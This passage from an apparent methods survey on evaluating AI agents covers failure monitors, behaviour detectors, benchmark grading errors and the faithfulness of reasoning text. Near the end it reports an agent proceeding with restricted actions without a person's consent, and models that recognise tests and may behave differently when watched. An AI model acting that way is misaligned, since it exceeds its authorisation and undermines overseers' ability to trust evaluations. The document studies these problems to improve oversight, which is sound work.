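For each measure, they calculated the difference between the two agents on every task, then estimated a 95% confidence interval for the average difference by repeatedly resampling the tasks. They counted the agents as different on that measure if the interval excluded zero.

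Some of these differences would appear by chance even between identical agents. To find out how many, Badertdinov and Golubev compared each agent with itself. They took four of its five runs on every task, divided them into two halves and applied the same test, repeating this with 100 random divisions.

| Measures that differ | One agent's runs split in half | Pairs with nearly equal solve rates |
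|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least 2 of 6 | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least 3 of 6 | 0.78% | 96.7% |

The first row shows why the control is necessary. If each of six independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 26% of comparisons between identical agents will show at least one difference. A difference on only one of the six measures is therefore weak evidence that two agents behave differently. Differences on three or more measures almost never arose by chance, but they occurred in 58 of the 60 real pairs.

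The test shows that these differences are reproducible, but they may be small, because many tasks with five runs each can reveal even a small difference. Two agents with matched overall solve rates may also solve different tasks, and an agent that solves harder ones may work differently for that reason. Badertdinov and Golubev acknowledge that matching on each task's outcome would be stricter.

The comparison covers three example tasks, which Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five runs in the same harness. On one, Opus averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.0 and 3.4. On another, Opus averaged 25.4 actions to explore and read, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.6. But GPT-5.6 Sol printed as many as 800 lines of a file with one command, so it may not have read less code.

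*How GUI Agents Fail* applies the stricter matching on a larger scale. It pairs runs from two models that have the same task, instructions, outcome and degree of completion. In 59.6% of the pairs of failed runs, the two models still differed by at least 0.2 on a process score.

### Recognising an agent from its actions

If agents have stable habits, they should be recognisable on tasks they have not attempted before. Badertdinov and Golubev tested this with 111 agents and 413 code repositories. They split the repositories in half and summarised each agent's behaviour in each half with eight numbers. Four measured how much the agent explored, read, edited and tested. The other four measured how varied its actions were, how often it switched between types of action, whether it inspected its changes after the last edit, and whether it finished without a passing test. These profiles left out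 outcomes, tool names, token counts and the total number of actions.

They then took an agent's profile from one half and looked for the most similar profile in the other. The closest match was the same agent in 85.1% of 222 searches, compared with 0.9% by chance. The rate was almost the same (85.5%) when they included only the 107 agents that used the same generic harness, so differences between harnesses do not explain the matches.

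Differences between tasks might make an agent's profile similar in both halves, because the agents had not all attempted the same mix of tasks. An agent tested mainly on tasks that need a lot of reading would have a high reading share in each half, whatever its habits.

A smaller test largely avoids this problem. Sixteen agents attempted the same 111 tasks in five programming languages, and Badertdinov and Golubev measured each agent's behaviour relative to the average for each task. They built a profile of each agent from some of the languages and tried to match it to the same agent's behaviour in the others. They identified the right agent in 90.3% of searches, compared with 6.25% by chance, although the rate fell to 56.3% for the worst split of the languages.

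This is good evidence that agents have habits that carry over between tasks, but the habits may be superficial. The shares of different actions alone identified the agent in 87.5% of searches, compared with 36.3% for measures of how the agent varied and switched its actions. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore describe the profiles as low-level signatures and do not interpret them as strategies or reasoning. A recognisable habit also need not affect whether the agent succeeds.

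### Why failed runs can look both longer and shorter

The number of steps in a run is the simplest behaviour to compare with success. Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 tasks. They made this comparison in two ways and got opposite results.

The same-agent comparison contrasted each agent's runs on tasks it solved with its runs on tasks it failed. Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. This controls for the agent but not for the difficulty of the tasks. Agents fail more often on hard tasks and take more steps on them, so failed runs would tend to be longer even if length had no effect on success.

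The same-task comparison covered the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, comparing the two groups on each task. Successful runs were now longer, averaging 44.0 steps to 39.6 for failed runs, and they were longer on 63% of the tasks. This controls for the task but not for the agent, so if stronger agents also take more steps, successful runs will be longer for that reason alone.

A small invented example shows how both results can be true of the same data.

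| Task | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 steps, solved | 20 steps, solved |
| Medium | 50 steps, solved | 40 steps, failed |
| Hard | 70 steps, failed | 60 steps, failed |

Each agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones. The strong agent's failed run took 70 steps, and its successful runs averaged 40. The weak agent's failed runs averaged 50, and its successful run took 20. But on the medium task, the only one where the outcomes differ, the successful run was longer. The table gives no evidence that either agent would do better by taking more or fewer steps.

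To separate length from difficulty and ability, an evaluator needs several runs of the same agent on the same task, some successful and some not. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each agent on each task.

### Reading first, testing and success

Mehtiyev and Assunção found clearer patterns in how agents used their steps. Agents that made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), as did agents that used more of their steps for validation (0.50). Agents that used more of their first ten steps for editing tended to solve fewer tasks (−0.78).

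Each of these correlations has only 19 data points, one for each agent, and none controls for the model. The agents ranged from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, and a newer model may both read more before editing and write better code. One exception to the correlations is an agent built on the model Doubao, which solved 78.5% of tasks with only 0.1% of its steps classified as validation, though the text patterns that identify validation may have missed its tests.

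Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each agent kept to much the same approach on simple and complex tasks. The monitor they suggest, which would flag runs in which the agent edits too early, would therefore mostly flag particular agents. It might not help predict which of one agent's runs would fail.

Researchers can better estimate a behaviour's effect by changing the behaviour in an experiment. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) first measured how often six models wrote new test files on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote them on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8% of all tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When agents wrote tests, they ran them more often on tasks they failed (6.45 times on average) than on tasks they solved (4.82), perhaps because harder tasks need more attempts.

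Chen and colleagues then gave four of the models new prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing test files. Agents started or stopped writing them as requested on 36.8–93.2% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of tasks solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. Token use or the number of model calls changed substantially for three of the four models.

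This experiment is better evidence than a correlation would be that writing more test files would not help agents solve many more tasks. It does not rule out a small benefit, because each agent made only one attempt at each task with each prompt, and a change of 13 tasks is 2.6 points, which is within the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. The experiment is also weak evidence about validation in general, because an agent that writes no new tests can still run the project's existing ones.

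*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, in which two agents attempted 17 tasks with varying amounts of background information. In one project, the information included a warning that the tests used a lot of resources. Agents given more of this information ran the full set of tests less often, but correctness did not measurably change. The experiment was too small to rule out differences of less than 10 to 15 points.

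### Telling hard tasks from failing runs

Many researchers have trained programs to predict from a partial trace whether a run will fail, so that a company can stop it early. They often report an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show that a predictor can reach such scores without using any data from the run, so a high score alone doesn't show that the early actions reveal much.

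In their example, the same agent attempted two tasks ten times each, solving task A nine times and task B once. A predictor given only the task assigns every run of A a failure score of 0.1 and every run of B a score of 0.9. Pairing each of the 10 failed runs with each of the 10 successful ones gives 100 pairs, and a tied score counts as half.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
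|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 9 × 9 = 81 | Failed run scores higher | 81 |
| A | A | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| B | B | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| A | B | 1 × 1 = 1 | Failed run scores lower | 0 |

The pooled AUROC, which uses all the pairs, is (81 + 4.5 + 4.5) / 100 = 0.90. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The predictor distinguishes the harder task from the easier one but is no better than chance at identifying which attempts at a given task will fail.

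In general, if *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent and the same task, then

pooled AUROC = *w* × within-task AUROC + (1 − *w*) × AUROC for all other pairs

In the example, *w* is 0.18. With hundreds or thousands of tasks it is close to zero, because most pairs combine runs from different tasks. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, *w* was at most 0.07%, so the pooled score showed almost nothing about whether a predictor could distinguish one attempt from another at the same task.

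They then trained predictors on the first few iterations of 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models in SWE-agent. The predictor in the last row of the table uses only the same model's failure rate in its other attempts at the same task.

| What the predictor sees | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 iterations | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 iterations | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 iterations | 0.722 | 0.599 |
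| First 20 iterations | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Past failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor that uses no data from the run has the best pooled score. The predictors that do use data from the run improve as it goes on, although some runs had already ended by the later rows. Among runs that lasted at least ten iterations, the within-task score still rose from 0.509 after one iteration to 0.598 after ten, so the improvement is not due only to short runs dropping out.

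Other researchers' monitors did no better early in a run. One of them, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when its within-task score was necessarily 0.50. After one step, its within-task score was still 0.49–0.52. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained predictors on two models' internal activations, to test whether these contained warning signs that the actions did not. The within-task scores averaged 0.509 and 0.513. Overall, early monitors had within-task scores between about 0.50 and 0.55.

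Some published scores are also too high because the predictor uses information that isn't available until the run ends. Researchers often test a monitor after, say, the first 25% of a run, but that cutoff depends on the run's final length. If the monitor receives 15 iterations, the final length can be calculated as 60. One monitor's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% point but 0.566 at a fixed iteration where it saw a similar amount of the run. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

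Failures were easier to recognise in weaker models. Among 17 models that attempted assistant tasks, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, so ability may not be the cause. But a monitor that works on an older model may well be useless on a newer one.

### When stopping a run pays

A within-task AUROC of 0.55 is better than chance, but that alone doesn't make it good enough for deciding when to stop a run. A monitor that stops a run by mistake may lose a solved task, and a correct stop saves only the tokens the agent had not yet used.

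Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how accurate a monitor must be to help a company with a fixed token budget, using simulations based on the token use and outcomes of recorded runs. Simulated monitors with different levels of accuracy could stop a run after five iterations. Stopping runs increased the number of tasks solved only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. With a different set of runs, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets of up to 10 million tokens. The required accuracy depends heavily on the tasks and the budget, but none of the early monitors came close to it.

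Knowing which tasks were hard was far more useful. In one simulation with a budget of 2 million tokens, the agent solved 162 tasks when they were chosen using another model's success rates, compared with 53 when it attempted tasks in rotation. This policy also relied on knowing each task's average token use in advance, which a company would not know for new work. A high pooled AUROC can therefore justify using a predictor to choose tasks, but not to stop runs.

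### Departing from the usual tools

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) examined whether the same model's successful and failed runs at the same task look different. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 office and technical tasks three times each. All three runs were available for 2,286 combinations of model and task. In 515 of these (22.5%), the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once, and Lee could analyse 488 of those 515.

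For each task, he defined a "canonical path" as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used. To avoid circularity, he left out all runs by models from the same family as the model he was scoring. A run's adherence is the Jaccard similarity between the set of tools it used and the canonical set.

A run therefore scores lower on adherence if it omits a canonical tool or uses other tools. Despite its name, the measure does not account for the order of the calls or their arguments.

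Successful runs had higher adherence than failed runs of the same model on the same task, by 0.060 on average (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). The gap remained when Lee adjusted for run length and when he excluded tools whose names revealed the subject of the task. Successful runs had higher adherence in only 59.8% of the model-task combinations.

Lee concludes that departing from the canonical path causes failure. He argues that when the same model repeats the same task, only the randomness in its choices can explain why one run succeeds and another fails. Since that randomness is unrelated to the task, he treats the departures as if an experimenter had assigned them at random.

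The design rules out task difficulty and model ability as explanations. But random choices affect everything in a run, not only adherence. For example, an agent that misreads a file may then use unnecessary tools and produce a wrong answer. The misreading would have caused both, so forcing the agent to use the canonical tools might not help. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between the runs could explain the result.

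Cause and effect could also run the other way, since an agent that is already in trouble may try other tools. One of Lee's examples fits this reading. The task was to create a milestone on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and the canonical set had three tools, for fetching data, writing a file and declaring the task finished. The successful run took six steps. The failed run was identical for five steps, then tried to fetch a web page instead, made 32 more calls outside the canonical set and ended without writing the file. Its adherence was low partly because it never finished the task.

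The timing is also consistent with this. The gap between successful and failed runs was indistinguishable from zero after 10%, 25% and 50% of the run, then 0.015 after 75% and 0.039 at the end. Lee sees this as gradual drift, and finds that a call outside the canonical set raises the probability of another by 22.7 percentage points. But we would also expect a late gap if agents use other tools after something has gone wrong, or if failed runs never reach the final steps.

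Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but he did not test this. The estimate assumes that a restarted run would reach the adherence of a successful run and that adherence causes success. Of the 515 combinations, 267 succeeded in one of three attempts and 248 in two, so an ordinary new attempt succeeds about 49% of the time. On that basis, restarting alone would achieve about half of the predicted gain.

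### Restarting a run from the middle

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran an experiment that comes closer to identifying causes. They took failed coding runs, rebuilt the exact state of the files after a given step and let the same agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of

*V*(*t*) = the probability that the agent succeeds, given everything up to step *t* and the steps it has left

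If *V* falls from 0.3 before a step to 0 after it, that step eliminated the agent's remaining chance of success, compared with what the agent would typically have done at that point. This comparison holds the agent, the task and the earlier part of the run fixed.

Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed runs by an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, on tasks that it solved in two to six of eight attempts. The largest drop in *V* typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The action at that point was a read in 81% of cases, not much more than the 75% of all steps that were reads. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 continuations to none in 32.

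These results partly support Lee's account. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. But the results cast doubt on his claim that early choices do not decide the outcome. An agent that reads the wrong file uses the same tool as one that reads the right file, so a measure based on tool names would not distinguish them. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks because the two studies used different tasks and models.

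Shen and colleagues also tried real restarts. For 30 of the runs, they identified the step after which a fresh attempt was clearly more likely to succeed than continuing, on average step 7. They then restarted the agent from the beginning with only its remaining steps. It succeeded in 39% of 240 attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

Restarting at the right moment can therefore help, but Shen and colleagues ran an average of 331 continuations per run to find that moment, including some for a separate test. No company could do this while an agent was working. The location of the largest drop is also uncertain. In simulations based on the measured curves, the procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The estimates are therefore better for learning when a group of runs tends to go wrong than for identifying which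 step ruined a particular run.

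## Testing whether a behaviour label is right

One detector could label the second look-up of order 118 a wasted repeat, while another could call it a careful check. A label such as "verified" is only a detector's output, so evaluators need to test the detector before relying on it.

### A calculator with planted errors

Adeniji and colleagues tested their own detectors on runs in which they knew what had gone wrong. In their experiment with the faulty calculator, eight models attempted 500 word problems twice each, for up to 1,000 runs per model. When the calculator returned a wrong value, whole numbers were off by one or two or had two neighbouring digits swapped, and other numbers were off by 5%. The researchers told the agents to use the calculator but didn't warn them that it could be wrong.

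The labels came from fixed rules:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Correct | The number after the last "FINAL ANSWER:" matches the known answer |
| Re-checked | The agent calls the calculator with an expression it already used in an earlier step |
| Wrong value used | The wrong value reaches the final answer, or appears in the next 30 steps without the true value |
| Wrong value replaced | The true value appears in the next 30 steps instead |
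| Inconclusive | Neither value appears |
| Silent override | The agent replaced the wrong value, never repeated the call, and used none of 19 phrases that signal noticing an error |

A fault is decidable if the rules can tell whether the agent used the wrong value or replaced it.

The re-check rule is crude. It would count two re-checks in the order-118 run because the agent repeated both a failed search and a successful look-up, but the repeated search was only a retry.

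### Silent override

Agents often replaced a wrong value without repeating the call or mentioning the error, as in the earlier run with 2 × 3. Adeniji and colleagues call this silent override. The verification detector misses these cases because it detects only repeated calls.

| Model | Decidable faults | Wrong value used | Silent override | Runs with a re-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-3 | 237 | 10% | 85% | 1% |
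| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 9% | 57% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 602 | 3% | 42% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 159 | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 385 | 11% | 36% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 387 | 8% | 22% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 317 | 4% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 1,006 | 2% | 10% | 28% |

Mistral-Large-3 used the wrong value after only 10% of decidable faults, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5, while Llama-3.1-70B used it after 63%. The re-check rate alone would make Mistral and Llama look equally careless, since neither repeated a calculation in more than about 1% of runs.

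The silent-override shares are approximate. The rule searches the model's text for signs that it noticed the error, so when a provider hides a model's reasoning, the rule can count an override as silent even though the model mentioned the error in the hidden text.

### Whether people agree with the label

One of the researchers reviewed 90 runs from a smaller pilot and judged whether the agent had genuinely verified its work. For the 81 runs where the comparison was possible, the published counts imply this table:

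| | Reviewer: verified | Reviewer: not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: verified | 4 | 12 |
| Detector: not verified | 2 | 63 |

The detector's label matched the reviewer's on 67 of the 81 runs (83%), fewer than the 75 that would have matched if the detector had never labelled a run "verified". Chance agreement is about 76%, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.29. The reviewer agreed with 4 of the detector's 16 "verified" labels.

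All 12 false alarms came from counting any repeated call as a check. Some of the agents were stuck in a loop, and others used the same expression twice within one step of reasoning. In the two missed cases, the agent explained why a result was wrong but didn't recalculate it.

These errors also bias comparisons between models. Nemotron-3-Ultra had the highest re-check rate in the larger experiment, but it also accounted for 10 of the 14 disagreements, so part of that rate may reflect looping.

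The review was itself weak because the reviewer chose the runs, could see the automatic labels, and confirmed all of a run's labels in one step for 67 of the 90 runs. Adeniji and colleagues therefore had two other people label 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing any earlier labels. One annotator's kappa with the verification detector was 0.28, and the other's was −0.18. The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.29, although they agreed on whether the final answer was correct for all 40 runs.

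The second result suggests that the concept of verification is flawed as well as the rule. If two careful readers can't agree on what counts as verification, no detector can match both. Narrower labels, such as "repeated the call", "replaced the value" and "stated that the result was wrong", would be better than "verified".

Simplifying a label improved agreement with a human in another experiment with planted faults. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, first had a language model sort agents' responses into no reaction, acknowledging a problem, and noticing a problem but explaining it away. Kappa between the model and a human was 0.47. Reducing the choice to whether the agent treated the result as a problem raised kappa to 0.69.

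Some labels are harder to apply consistently than others. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two researchers labelled 185 runs by agents that operate graphical interfaces, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.47 for "other" problems to 0.79 for loops. Planning seems harder to recognise. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared a language model's labels with a person's on 56 steps. The model labelled 22 steps as planning and the person labelled 11 (kappa 0.22). In *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), raters agreed no more than expected by chance on why certain runs had failed (kappa −0.006), so the paper uses that label only for description.

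### Checking easy results and hard ones

The arithmetic experiment might suggest that some models habitually check their tools. To test this, Adeniji and colleagues gave five of the models 280 chemistry questions, mostly about the energies of molecules. The agents had a tool for finding a molecule, another for retrieving its stored properties, and the same calculator. Each call again had a 15% chance of a fault. A model can multiply 2 by 3 without a tool, but it can't work out a molecule's energy without one.

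Agents used the wrong retrieved value in 681 of 702 decidable cases (97%). They repeated a faulty look-up after 2 of 718 faults. Accuracy was 75–86% when the first look-up returned the right value and 2–4% when it did not.

The researchers call this a structural limit, because the agent has nothing to compare a retrieved energy with. That may explain why the agents didn't suspect a fault, but they could still have checked the value by looking it up again. Each call had its own chance of a fault, so a second look-up would usually have returned the right value.

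The agents also accepted the calculator's wrong results more often on chemistry, using them in 63.1% of decidable faults, compared with 10.8% on arithmetic. Three of the five models repeated 41–70% of the faulty calculations on arithmetic, but no model repeated any on chemistry. The size of the increase is uncertain because the planted errors differed between the tasks. Most arithmetic errors changed a whole number slightly, while the chemistry errors shifted a decimal by 5%. The results are still good evidence that checking on easy tasks does not predict checking on hard ones. Evaluators should report verification separately for each tool and type of task.

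### Unequal exposure to faults

A natural way to measure the harm from faults is to compare runs that encountered one with runs that did not. But if every call has a 15% chance of a fault, the chance that a run of *n* calls contains at least one is

1 − 0.85ⁿ

The chance that a run has at least one fault is 39% with 3 calls and 96% with 20. Struggling agents tend to make more calls, so their runs are more likely to end up in the group with faults, and many of them would have failed without a fault (exposure bias).

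For Nemotron-3-Ultra, which looped more than any other model, this comparison gave an accuracy gap of about 26 points. Adeniji and colleagues then compared runs whose first calculator call was faulty with the rest. Chance alone decides whether the first call is faulty, so the agent's later behaviour cannot affect the grouping. The gap fell to 8.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16.0), so about two-thirds of the apparent harm came from how the runs were grouped. The smaller figure measures only the effect of a fault on the first call, because later calls could be faulty in both groups.

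Another solution is to give every agent the same fault at the same point. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with recorded workflows from an e-commerce company. It stopped each recording at a chosen result and made three versions of that result, with the correct value, a plausible wrong value and a visible error. An agent then continued from that point. Across 167 points, ten models solved 72–83% of tasks after the correct value, 51–56% after the visible error and 28–40% after the wrong value.

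This makes the agents comparable, but each has to continue work it did not begin. An agent might question inherited results more or less than its own.

### Censored runs and failed requests

Nemotron-3-Ultra solved 83.1% of the arithmetic problems, or 95.3% of those it answered. The figures differ because 79 runs hit the step limit and 49 stopped without an answer. The limit censored only the 79. If we count the other 49 as failures, the model's accuracy without a step limit would be between 83.1% (if none of the 79 would have succeeded) and 91.0% (if all of them would have). Reporting this range is more informative than reporting either original figure.

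Leaving out censored runs can make agents look better. In the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit. These runs averaged 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the rest, so excluding them would raise the overall average by about half a point.

Censoring affects behaviour labels too, because an agent that has not checked its work when the run is cut off at step 50 might have done so at step 51. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) handles a similar problem with survival analysis, a method from medical statistics. The method estimates the chance that an event happens at each step in runs where it has not happened yet. A censored run contributes data up to the point where it stopped.

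The method assumes that the reason for stopping is unrelated to what the agent would have done next. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that this assumption is most plausible when a run ends at a step limit set in advance. If a run ends because the agent wrote a malformed tool call, the agent's own behaviour ended it, so evaluators should record the run as a failure to follow the required format rather than as censored.

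Sometimes the software that serves the model causes the failure. In the chemistry experiment, 359 of gpt-oss-20b's runs ended because the server returned the model's tool call as plain text, which the harness could not run. On the questions without planted faults, accuracy is 52% if these failures count as wrong answers and 97% if they are excluded. The second figure better reflects the model's ability, but it covers only 53% of the runs. The failures occurred when the model requested several look-ups at once, so the remaining questions were probably easier than average.

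A request can also fail before the model runs. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) found that Ollama, a program for running models locally, rejected every request to Phi-3 and Gemma-3 that included tools. The researchers' harness retried, gave up and saved a generic error message as though the model had written it. Anyone analysing the log would report that these models never called a tool. Both models responded to the same request under another program, llama.cpp.

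An unsuitable setting can have the same effect. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a cybersecurity test because the benchmark limited output to five tokens and the provider required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the answers. With the limit raised to 16, the score was 81.4%.

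### Errors in benchmark verdicts

The label "solved" also needs testing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) audited four tool-use benchmarks. Three experts reviewed the full traces of 496 tasks, settled their disagreements and compared their verdicts with the official ones.

| Benchmark | Method of scoring | Tasks | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
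| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Checks of calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge comparing claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| τ²-bench | Checks of the database and the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| Total | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of the others. These cost $402 and $306, so the agent correctly answered $708. The database and all five expected actions were right, but the benchmark failed the run because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

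Errors in the other direction were rarer on τ²-bench, accounting for 3 of the 11. In one, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without trying to process the returns. The run passed because the database was supposed to remain unchanged. A correct refusal would also leave it unchanged, so whether this verdict was wrong depends on whether the shop's policy allowed the returns.

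LiveMCPBench was the least reliable of the four. By default, a language model writes new grading criteria for every task each time the benchmark runs, and a judge then applies them. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on the same 95 tasks 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent redid the tasks in every run, so the spread reflects changes in both its behaviour and the grading. Repeatedly grading one fixed set of traces would isolate the variation due to grading.

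The audit tested only one model per benchmark, so the error rates may differ for other agents. It also introduced a new benchmark, whose verdicts matched the experts' in 95.5% of 420 cases. The new benchmark's tasks and models differed from those in the audited benchmarks, so this agreement rate does not show that its scoring method is better.

The judge in *RITE* seems to have been too strict. Zhang and colleagues had three people independently label each of 100 runs, and their majority verdict matched the judge's on 76 (kappa of 0.32). The published precision and recall imply that people considered 89 of the runs solved and the judge only 69, so the success rates reported for *RITE* are probably too low. The differences between its three conditions are more reliable, provided that the judge was equally strict in each.

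### A procedure for testing a detector

Evaluators can combine the safeguards from these studies into six steps.

1. Replay the recorded calls to confirm that the log and any planted faults are right. Adeniji and colleagues reproduced every recorded tool call in their larger arithmetic experiment this way, as Gurram did for most of his. The step matters because fault injectors have faults of their own. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) found that 204 of its 3,319 planted errors were defective, including 20 that changed nothing of substance, such as turning 0 into −0.0. Replay can also reveal wrong values that an outcome score misses. In *ProbeID* (2026), 93 of 1,476 results from tampered tools differed from those of trusted copies, although the measured success rate was 100%. Calls that change something, such as a refund, should be replayed only in a copy of the environment.

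2. Run the detector on cases with a known answer, including runs where nothing went wrong. Kraishan's label for noticing a problem appeared in 58.8% of runs with a silent fault, but also in 26.8% of fault-free runs where the call had succeeded. Without the second figure, the first would look much more impressive. Planted cases can also be too easy. A detector in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) found all 50 planted failures, but the planted failures removed exactly the tool calls that it looks for. The paper acknowledges that this result was guaranteed.

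3. Have at least two people label a fresh sample without seeing the detector's labels. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend sampling from every category and including runs that the detector did not flag, since those are the only place to find missed cases. The protocol in *Beyond Task Success* (2026) also excludes runs that helped to develop the rules, as Badertdinov and Golubev did when testing their parser. Adeniji's team revised the rule for recovery from faults after reviewing some runs, and it then matched the reviewer on all 19 comparable cases. Its kappa with the two blind annotators was 0.32 and 0.64.

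4. Use the sample to correct the detector's totals. If the detector flags a share *f* of cases, people confirm a share *p* of the flagged sample, and they find the behaviour in a share *m* of the unflagged sample, the corrected share is *f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × *m*. The silent-override rule flagged 32% of decidable faults in seven models. Correcting this with the blind annotators' labels gives about 34% for one and 56% for the other. Most of the difference comes from eight cases in which the agent repeated the call, which the rule excludes but one annotator counted. Without those cases, both estimates are about 34%. The samples were small, but they show how much a total can depend on one detail of a definition.

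5. Publish the limits of the label with the result. Readers need to know how many runs the detector could judge, how many were censored, how many failed because of the server, and the kappa as well as the raw agreement. The number of inconclusive cases can depend heavily on the detector. When Adeniji's team revised the rule for whether an agent used a wrong value, inconclusive faults in the same Nemotron-3-Ultra runs fell from 56 of 155 to 6.

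6. Rerun both the agent and the detector. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. With a planted timeout, 59.6% of runs reached the state of a fault-free run. Measured against 100%, the timeout would seem to have ruined two runs in five, but nearly as many would have differed without it. Repetition also prevents false conclusions about settings. Nemotron-3-Ultra solved 21 of 30 pilot problems with the standard limits and up to 27 with others, which made the limits look important. When the researchers repeated the standard condition with two new sets of random faults, it solved 27 both times.

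## Deciding how far to trust the agent's reasoning text

A well-tested detector can show that the agent looked up order 118 twice, but not why. If the model wrote "checking that it still hasn't shipped" before the second lookup, an evaluator would have some reason to classify that lookup as a check. The strength of that reason depends on whether the sentence reflects what led the model to look up the order again.

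### What reasoning text can add

Reasoning text can contain an agent's intentions, the alternatives it rejected, its doubts about a tool and its suspicion that it is being tested. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model writing "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The tool call would show only the transfer, so an evaluator would have to work out from the observations who had asked for it.

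*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) gives an example of a rejected alternative that would be missing from a record of the model's answer alone. A version of the open model OLMo-3 calculated that the answer to an exam question was C, noted that data attached to the question gave B, and wrote that it would go with B without being sure why.

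The reasoning text can also show how an agent understood an observation. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges with limits on what it could attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent often asked the user for permission for certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, it had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated. The calls and observations alone would not show whether the agent had mistaken the messages for a person's consent.

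An agent that thinks it is being tested may behave differently because it believes nobody will suffer the consequences. When OpenAI reran 54,218 internal coding tasks in a simulation, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2.8%. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

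But these remarks are hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute could not tell how far Astra's suspicions affected its actions. It also noted that in past security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated. A model that writes "this is probably a test" may be mistaken, and it might have acted the same way without the suspicion.

### Faithfulness and accuracy

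Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what drove the agent's behaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, define faithful text as text that matches the computation the model performed. Text can also be accurate about the environment, which is a separate property, but some papers use "faithful" for both. For example, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) calls text unfaithful if it contradicts what the agent observed.

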